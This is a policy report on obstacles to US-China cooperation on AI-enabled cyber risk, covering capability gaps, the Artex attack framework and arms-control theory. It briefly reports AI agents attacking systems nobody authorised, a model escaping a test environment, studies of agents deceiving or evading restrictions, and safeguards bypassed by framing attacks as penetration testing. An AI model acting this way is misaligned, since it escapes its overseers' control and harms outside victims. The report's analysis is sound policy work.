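# Obstacles to US-China cooperation on frontier AI risk under cyber competition

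## Which AI risks do the United States and China share?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete with each other over it. The American government restricts the advanced chips that Chinese firms can buy and accuses some of those firms of copying American models. The Chinese government objects to both and promotes its own international AI bodies. Yet the two countries share some risks. Criminals anywhere can use AI to break into computers in either country, and in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, which became the SI Dialogue in September (the American side says "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese side says just "AI").

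Hacking is the most pressing of these shared dangers, but each government also wants an advantage over the other in it. To manage the danger together, they would have to share some information about what their AI systems can do and where their defences are weak, which either could use to attack the other.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI cyber capability is an AI system's ability to find, exploit or repair vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break in, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it.

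A closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and users send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its internal parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can download, run and alter it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests both kinds. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI credits open weights with benefits including private hosting, low cost and some kinds of safety research. But releasing the weights permanently removes the developer's ability to watch for abuse, ban users or withdraw the model, all of which remain possible with a closed model. Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection because people who have the weights can often undo that training.

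A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things, and developers or governments often run one before release. AISI uses two kinds for hacking. The first is a set of separate problems, 70 of them in the July comparison, graded from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a good score is stronger evidence that a model could attack a small, neglected network than that it could attack a well-guarded bank.

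### Three groups of risk

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) applies these categories to the United States and China. Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes from inside the Chinese policy debate but faults both governments.

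Xiao sees misuse as the clearest opening for early cooperation and would begin with AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. One country cannot contain misuse alone because models and their users cross borders. If the United States forced every American developer to keep its best model closed, a criminal could still download a Chinese one. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, so their framing calls for some caution. But the harm is no longer hypothetical. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a Bloomberg report of November 2026, cite the American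 security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. China cannot contain misuse alone either, because its rules do not bind American developers, whose closed models are stronger.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the new talks in similar terms. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, quotes him as wanting to "make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models". That aim makes sense for closed models, but it comes too late once a model's weights are public. The two governments could then only discuss what developers should release next.

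Xiao's category covers criminals and terrorists but leaves out hacking by the two states. This makes agreement easier to imagine, but a model that can break into a hospital's systems for a gang can also do it for an intelligence service. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from before the September agreement, is warier of starting with cyber because of American complaints about Chinese hacking. It suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be easier to address, because neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to reach third parties.

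Malfunction means that a system does harm its operators did not intend. In a widely cited case from July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Xiao, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the incident. Both companies were American, but the failure did not depend on that, and the agents could as easily have attacked a server in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* mentions a Reuters count of at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, though with no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. A few weeks later, Ding and Anderson reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had broken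 out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

A government can require strict testing at home and still be harmed by an agent that someone else tested badly. Rivals also have the particular problem that an agent's accidental break-in to a foreign power grid looks much like an attack to the country affected. Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to tell an accident from an attack, so an accident could draw retaliation.

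Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI across a society, and Xiao includes among them the effects on employment, education and children. Xiao thinks this may be the least sensitive topic and the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. Both countries face these risks, but each can do a good deal about them separately, so the claim that one country cannot cope alone is weakest here. For example, a contributor to ChinaFile describes a court in Hangzhou that ruled against a company for dismissing a worker whose job AI could now largely do. However, national measures cannot determine how fast the technology arrives. Companies around the world now run Chinese open-weight models, and a country that slows adoption to protect its workers faces competitors elsewhere that do not.

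*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue those goals jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent for AI without setting up any joint work. Its example of collaboration is the American and British AI safety institutes testing models together. Other scholars use these words differently, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction is still useful because two rivals can coordinate while disclosing very little, whereas joint testing requires at least one of them to grant some access.

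Bucknall and colleagues also list reasons why rivals cooperate. The first, which applies to both misuse and malfunction, is that no single actor is able to manage certain risks alone. The United States and China have acted on this reasoning before, in agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency.

### How close the two countries are

A larger capability gap means the leading side has more to give away. The gap also determines how long defenders have to prepare before abilities now available only through closed services become free to download.

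In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on separate problems as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step cyber range, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the problems and did worse on the range. AISI adds that the results don't apply to other abilities and can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

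Because the frontier has been moving fast, a model only months behind can score much lower. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on one benchmark for developing exploits, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the American models averaged 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so those scores show the models' full ability and overstate what a member of the public could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the offensive work, so its scores reflect what an ordinary user could get from it.

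Newer estimates of how far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, trails the closed frontier fall within AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind, on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The American government estimates the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times. The difference matters because a four-month gap would put GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos Preview, which dates from April, while a gap of six or seven months would put it behind. Anthropic's own test supports the shorter gap, since GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

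Results from other tests vary more. The Straits Times also reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a trial in which GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model matched or beat five American models at finding flaws planted in web applications. The American models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and every model worked inside the testing company's own software. The result is good evidence that a cheap Chinese model can do useful work of this kind, but not that the overall gap has closed.

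AISI's warning about other abilities was justified. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that the model matched an American model from February 2026 in hacking but one from December 2025 in overall ability, which put it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI, using a different index of general ability, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026.

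The open-weight gap is also an imperfect measure of the gap between the countries, because scores for published Chinese models may understate what Chinese developers can build. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive abilities of new models before releasing them. No public test covers what either government holds in secret. Agreement on the size of the gap would not settle what to do about it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

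### Who could test, and who could negotiate

The United States and China each divide responsibility for frontier AI among many agencies. The table, based on Asia Society's description, lists those that matter most for talks about hacking.

| Country | Body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers |
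| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers intelligence and works on both cyber attack and cyber defence |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Supplies operational and technical expertise on cyber defence |
| United States | Treasury | Led the trade negotiations from which the AI talks emerged |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data, and registers AI services |
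| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industrial policy and technical standards |
| China | Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Handles intelligence and state security, with strong cyber expertise |
| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutes, some of which test models |

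None of these bodies can both evaluate a frontier model and commit its government to anything. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". The phrase also fits the slightly different problem Xiao uses it to describe, which is that companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments have the power to decide.

On the American side, CAISI knows the most about testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let it examine their models, but it cannot stop a release and its political position is weak. According to Asia Society, the White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic, and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations. Any such pause was short or partial, since the Kimi K3 results appeared in July. The NSA has far more influence. An executive order of June 2026 gives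 national security agencies the lead in a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers may volunteer up to 30 days' access for this test before release. But the NSA is an intelligence agency with an offensive mission, and Asia Society doubts that it should take part in the first rounds of talks with China. The Treasury has influence with the President but a small staff and little background in AI.

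China's foreign ministry is in a similar position. It takes part in talks but has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the CAC, MIIT or the security services. Those bodies have power over parts of the problem, but Asia Society finds no Chinese agency with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. CnAISDA, which can look from abroad like China's version of CAISI, is a network that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. When CAISI tested Kimi K3 with AISI, it was working with another government laboratory, but it has no such partner in Beijing.

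A delegation can draw on several agencies at once, but according to Asia Society, nobody is responsible for turning what the testers know into a position that the security agencies will accept and the diplomats can defend. Its main precedent is the one earlier round of official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led those talks, which lapsed when the American administration changed. A single round is weak evidence, and distrust between the two governments could explain much of the outcome. Asia Society grants that distrust is fundamental and makes the narrower claim that even willing leaders would find it hard to get from a meeting to a working arrangement. It adds that, as of mid-2026, American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

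## Why does learning to defend software also teach how to attack it?

Even if Washington and Beijing settled who should speak for each of them, their experts would struggle to find much about hacking that was safe to share, because defenders and attackers both need to know where a system is weak. They search for vulnerabilities in almost the same way, measure an AI model's ability with almost the same tests, and use much of the same software. Their work differs later, when the defender has to repair the system and the attacker has to break in unnoticed.

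### The overlap

Someone looking for a vulnerability reads a program's code, or feeds it unusual input until it misbehaves, and then works out why. The finder can then write a patch or an exploit, and the search looks the same either way. An AI model that searches well therefore helps whoever runs it. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, an article on advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that faster discovery can improve security testing but may also leave organisations less time to respond. There are early signs of attackers using AI this way. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers used an AI tool called Cairn to find what may have been a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. If the product's maker had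 run the same search first, it could have issued a patch.

Suspicious code may be harmless, so developers who receive many reports want to know which ones matter. The usual way to prove that a weakness is real is to build a small working attack, known as a proof of concept, which also gives an attacker a start on an exploit. Help Net Security's *Strix* (2025) describes a free tool whose AI agents behave like human attackers and confirm each weakness this way, so the developer can see exactly what to fix.

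Testers measure a model's attack ability in a similar way, by having it attack a simulated network. A written exam would be safer, but it could not show how dangerous the model is, because a model may know about an attack without being able to carry it out. The practical test produces a score and a record of everything the model tried. The score reveals little about method, but the record of a successful run may show which approaches work, and the testing software may help someone else get better performance from the same model.

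Companies have long paid specialists to attack their systems with permission, a practice called penetration testing. The same software can probe anyone else's network. The only difference is the owner's permission, which the software cannot check. AI models have the same limitation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that attackers favoured DeepSeek's Flash models partly because these showed no observable safeguards when the attackers presented their work as penetration testing. But a model that refused every such request could not help defenders test their own systems. The NCSC's plan for future cyber defence, FutureScot reports, pairs "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks.

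### Where defence and attack part

Once a flaw is confirmed, fixing it is slow and involves many people. The developer must write a fix that does not break anything customers rely on, test it and publish it. Every owner then has to install it, and some will delay because an update can interrupt a hospital ward or a payroll. Faster discovery adds to this work, and one official in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* says it is forcing organisations to patch more often. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports warnings from American and other Western officials that rushed repairs could cause outages.

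An attacker needs only one way in but has to make it work reliably. A proof of concept that works on a test machine may crash a real one and alert its owner. The attacker also has to choose targets worth the effort, stay unnoticed and know what to take. None of these skills helps anyone write a patch, and learning to write patches does not teach an attacker to stay hidden.

So far, AI tools have given attackers more speed than stealth. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) cites the NCSC's observation that automated attack tools generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, which makes them easier to detect. The NCSC also warned that developers may design later tools to avoid detection.

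### What a rival gains from being told early

How much a warning helps a rival depends heavily on when it arrives. In an invented example, 1,000 computers run the same program. Its maker finds a vulnerability on day 0 and publishes a patch on day 10. Owners install the patch at a steady pace, and half the computers have it by day 40. A rival who learns the details can use the flaw the same day, while a rival who gets no warning needs three days to work it out from the published patch. The rival's opportunity can be measured in computer-days, each of which is one vulnerable computer that the rival can attack for one day.

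| When the rival learns of the flaw from the finder | Computers still vulnerable that day | Rival's computer-days up to day 40 | Gain over never hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1,000 | 32,500 | 12,900 |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 22,500 | 2,900 |
| Day 40 | 500 | 19,600 | 0 |
| Never | n/a | 19,600 | n/a |

A rival who hears on day 0 has all 1,000 computers open for ten days, which makes 10,000 computer-days. Over the next 30 days an average of 750 remain open, which adds 22,500. A rival who never hears starts on day 13, when 950 are open, and collects about 19,600 by day 40. (The table rounds to the nearest hundred.)

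The count understates the value of hearing about the flaw on day 0. No patch exists during those ten days, so even a defence ministry that would install one within hours is vulnerable. The rival can also leave behind a hidden way back in, which a later patch may not remove. After a real intrusion in October 2026 at ConnectWise, an American IT company, its chief executive warned that closing off the affected connections did not end any access the attackers had already established inside customers' systems (Singh 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

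In this example, hearing about the flaw on day 10 saves the rival only three days of work. The warning on day 40 doesn't help the rival attack, because it worked out the flaw weeks earlier. Half the computers are still vulnerable, but the rival can already attack them, and many probably belong to owners who neglect security.

A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what the developer changed. If the new version checks the length of some input, for instance, the old one probably failed when that input was too long. The public notices that accompany patches make the flaw even easier to find. Attackers on underground forums have claimed to exploit flaws within hours of disclosure using an AI tool called HexStrike, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, though boasts on such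 forums are poor evidence.

If AI cuts the rival's three days to a few hours, a warning on day 10 is almost useless to it, and a government gives up very little by sending one. But people who are slow to patch face more danger, because a rival that gets no warning now has nearly the full 22,500 computer-days. In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC considers it almost certain that AI will help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

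The rival may run the same program, so it may have been vulnerable for the same ten days to a country that knew about the flaw. The finder sees its silence until day 10 as ordinary caution, but the rival cannot tell whether the finder spent those days writing a patch or using the flaw.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced this choice on a large scale when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it could write working exploits. Outsiders could check only a small part of this at the time, because most of the flaws had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

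Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to selected defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing. These were mainly large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, and none were Chinese. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted the defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible before then.

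AISI provided some independent evidence. In April it ran the model ten times on its 32-step simulated network, and the model completed the whole attack in three runs. In May a later version completed it in six of ten. With so few runs, two equally capable versions could easily differ by three, so the results are only weak evidence that the later version was better.

A model that finishes the range has connected many stages of an attack without human help, an ability that tests on separate problems cannot measure. But the network is undefended, and its builders made sure there was a route through it. A real network may have no such route, or one that only a patient intruder could follow. The range also cannot confirm Anthropic's larger claim about finding new flaws in mature software, because the testers planted the weaknesses.

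The defenders' head start may have been short. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, came out in August, about four months after Glasswing began. Even if the true gap is six or seven months, defenders had only that long to find flaws, write patches and persuade owners to install them.

### The Artex case

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released Artex to everyone at once by putting it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, a user names a target and a goal in ordinary language, and the software divides the goal into smaller tasks for AI agents. The agents use existing security tools to examine the target, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Artex has no AI model of its own and can connect to American models, such as Claude and GPT, or Chinese ones, such as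 DeepSeek and Kimi. Its stated purpose was to help security teams test systems they owned or had permission to assess.

Attackers were using Artex by August. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to steal personal data from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in China who wanted money (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). The developer withdrew the code the next day, citing the misuse, but other people had copies and kept adapting them. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of Artex and began selling a professional version, though Microsoft does not link the company to any attack.

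Nobody knows how many people use Artex for attacks. Check Point, another security company, counted 1,608 Artex control panels open to the internet in November, but some may belong to legitimate testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the research company Censys found 1,465 machines in a similar count, and about a tenth of them also ran another tool common in cyberattacks. The article compares Artex to Cobalt Strike, an older penetration-testing product that criminals also adopted.

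Two American companies have tied Artex to groups they consider linked to China. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise break-in to one such group, Storm-0940, which then tried to get into the accounts of ConnectWise's customers. The group sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, but Singh notes that most of its attempts failed. CrowdStrike said another group, Vapor Panda, began using Artex on 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew it. Within two weeks the group had more than 200 targets, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor and defence organisations, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. A human operator directed the work in Mandarin, and iTnews quotes a Google researcher as saying there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

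CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 1 December, states that attackers used Artex and similar tools in numerous incidents at US federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA adds that the tools make attacks faster and more numerous, but that attackers still use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities. The alert does not name any victims or attribute the attacks to a country, and a CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had hit.

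The link to China comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times for an article of 4 December. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), a second-hand account from a newsroom that uses AI tools, reports that the officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. The officials and outside experts thought China-linked hackers using Artex had "likely" broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

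Accounts of the article differ on whether Artex was involved in the CIA breach. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* links the tool to the breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, while the New York Post, which Inquisitr cites, links it to all three. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in the Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. One version of the story's headline calls the systems classified, but an American official told the Associated Press that the CIA incident involved no classified information, Gulf News reports. It remains unclear how serious the breaches were and whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier years.

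China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, saying that China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities" and objecting to the use of cybersecurity issues to smear it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The embassy also called for more international dialogue and new rules on cybersecurity. President Trump played down the matter, saying that the US and China spy on each other.

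Artex, a free tool for defenders, became a common tool for attackers within about three months, and its developer could not take it back. Nobody needed a leak or an exchange between governments to get it, because anyone could download it. This spread is much better documented than Chinese involvement. The New York Post treated the use of Artex as a major sign of that involvement, but it is weak evidence on its own, since criminals use the tool and Microsoft has also seen North Korean state groups using it. Investigators may hold better evidence, but they have not published it.

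### Can defenders win by patching first?

Some hope that the overlap will favour defenders in the long run. A software maker can run the best available model over its own code before release, when attackers have not yet seen it. Each repair protects every user who installs it and forces attackers who relied on that flaw to find another. If a mature program has a limited number of serious flaws, attackers should eventually run short of them. Project Glasswing relies on much the same reasoning. The record of Artex also offers some support, since most of Storm-0940's attempts failed and CISA mostly recommends familiar precautions.

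The argument depends on owners installing the patches. In the example above, half had not done so a month after publication. Some systems may never get a patch. *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, an ITPro article on the NCSC's annual report, describes old equipment, in sectors such as energy, that was never designed to connect to the internet. An industry executive quoted in the article says that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern security controls.

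Many break-ins also don't depend on a flaw that a patch could remove. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC found that tools like Artex mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* relays a different account from the New York Times, in which Artex floods targets with attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities that owners have not patched. Both accounts may be right about different attacks. To the extent that the NCSC is right, finding and patching flaws faster will help less than the hopeful argument suggests, although defenders can use similar tools to find their own weak passwords and configuration mistakes.

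Defenders also have more to lose when automation goes wrong. An attacker can let an agent try thousands of actions and ignore any damage, but a defender's agent might shut down the service it was protecting. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that this constraint has more to do with organisational politics than with technology, and that automated defence may struggle to keep up because of it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. He recommends removing unneeded services, features and old credentials. This protects against undiscovered flaws and reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

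The evidence suggests that AI favours attackers in the near term. Companies that help victims of hacking told Reuters in late November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig. They did not attribute the whole increase to AI, and they profit from demand for their services. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* sees strong potential for better defences but says that for now AI makes attacks easier and faster. The hopeful argument is most plausible for large software makers that can update their customers' computers automatically, and much weaker for a water company with 20-year-old equipment and no security staff.

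Even where the argument holds, it gives rivals little reason to tell each other about a flaw before a patch exists. Defenders can patch first only if they learn of the flaw before attackers do and keep it secret while they fix it. If the rival government is one of the likely attackers, telling it on day 0 would give up that advantage.

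## When can rivals afford to be open with each other?

Secrecy about a flaw can look hostile to a rival even when its purpose is defensive. Political scientists studied similar problems with navies, missiles and inspectors long before AI, and they have a fairly precise account of when hostile states can allow each other to inspect their capabilities. By that account, AI cyber capability is close to the hardest case, though some kinds of sharing require much less openness than others.

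### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that there is no world government to enforce promises between states. Each state has to protect itself, and many of the ways it does so make other states less safe. This security dilemma can arise even when nobody wants a fight. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as aimed at Britain.

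Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Combining these two factors gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive arms look like offensive ones | Doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states arm like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
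| Defensive arms look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and arms purchases give warning of it | Doubly stable |

If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other. A country with only forts, fixed guns and a small army cannot invade its neighbour, so its choice of weapons is some evidence of its plans. Jervis accepts that many weapons can serve either purpose, since the same tank can lead an invasion or stop one. But he thinks some are clearly better suited to one than the other, and that weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive.

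A zero-day exploit is a means of attack that relies on surprise, while a patch is defensive because nobody can use it to break into a foreign network. The AI model that finds the flaw is harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis describes a similar difficulty with missile submarines. A state could reassure its rival by giving up research into hunting them, but it would then know less about how well its own submarines could hide. Likewise, a government that stopped testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks would know less about its own defences.

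Attackers seem to have the advantage for now, so AI cyber capability is closest to the doubly dangerous case. But it is less dangerous than the worst version of that case, in which wrongly trusting a rival once could destroy a country. Few break-ins threaten a country's survival, and Jervis argues that states that can survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what others do.

### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

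Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies this reasoning to hacking. A government that wants to defend itself needs to know what its rival's hackers are planning, and it can learn a good deal by breaking into the rival's networks. But the access that lets an intruder read files may also let it delete them or shut the machines down, so a rival that discovers the intruder cannot easily tell whether it came to spy or to attack. Waiting to find out is risky, because a serious attack often depends on access gained well in advance. Two governments can therefore break into each other's networks for defensive reasons and each conclude that the other is preparing an attack.

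Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, takes a simpler view of Chinese hacking in Taiwan, calling it espionage, even on an industrial scale, as long as the hackers switch nothing off. That test is easier to apply after a break-in than during one. In a July 2026 intrusion that Lee describes, up to eight AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwanese government systems, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but did not name a culprit. The stolen records suggest spying, but access to an energy company could serve either spying or sabotage. If an agent picks its next target by itself, even its operator's intentions may not explain why it entered a particular system.

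### The transparency condition

Letting the rival look would seem to be the obvious cure for suspicion. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do it. In their model, two states could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing on a limit, but one of them might cheat. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to make it not worth trying. Yet inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, their government may prefer using that knowledge to keeping the deal. When the watching side cannot detect cheating well enough by itself, a deal is possible only if

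least transparency needed ≤ most transparency bearable

Both terms in the condition are probabilities of catching a violation. The minimum needed is the lowest probability that makes cheating unprofitable. The maximum a state can bear is the highest probability inspectors can reach before what they learn becomes too useful for an attack. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm, in which case each must be able to bear the exposure.

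The numbers in the next table are invented. A state that keeps the deal gets a benefit worth 10, and one that secretly gains the banned weapon gets 45 but loses the deal. A state that tries, fails and is caught also loses the deal. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given year and *d* is the chance of detecting one that fails, cheating does not pay when 10 × (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) is at least 45*p* minus the cost of trying. (This leaves out the model's discount for later years.)

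| | Missiles in silos | AI cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of trying | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected gain, before counting the lost deal | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Least transparency needed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Most transparency bearable | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes, from 0.3 to 0.6 | No |

With missiles, an attempt to cheat has a 0.1 chance of succeeding and a 0.27 chance of failing and being caught. The cheater's expected loss is 3.7, which equals the expected gain. In this example, cheating on AI is twice as likely to succeed and costs slightly less. Those differences alone raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 0.3 to 0.8.

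The minimum transparency an agreement needs depends on how quickly and reliably a state could cheat, and on how much power it would gain. A missile silo takes time to dig and is easy to see, whereas a developer can adapt an AI model for attack without building anything visible. The agreed limit also matters. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons change the balance more when the other side has none.

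How much transparency rivals can tolerate depends on what else inspectors would see. Inspectors can count missile silos without opening a missile. But to check whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks, they would have to run it or study its test records, and either could teach them something about attacking. The same data centre may also hold commercial secrets or military work. In the example, inspectors catch only a fifth of violations with the most access that both governments could tolerate.

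States can sometimes avoid this problem by watching each other from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit this way, since they are not large or visibly different from civilian technology. Chinese open-weight models are a partial exception, because CAISI can download and test them without Beijing's permission. But this works only for models that Chinese developers publish, and Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models.

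In the model, rivals could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying. However tempting it was to cheat, inspectors could look harder. Distrust increases the monitoring needed, but a deal fails only because monitoring endangers the state that allows it. This contradicts the common view that rivals must first learn to trust each other.

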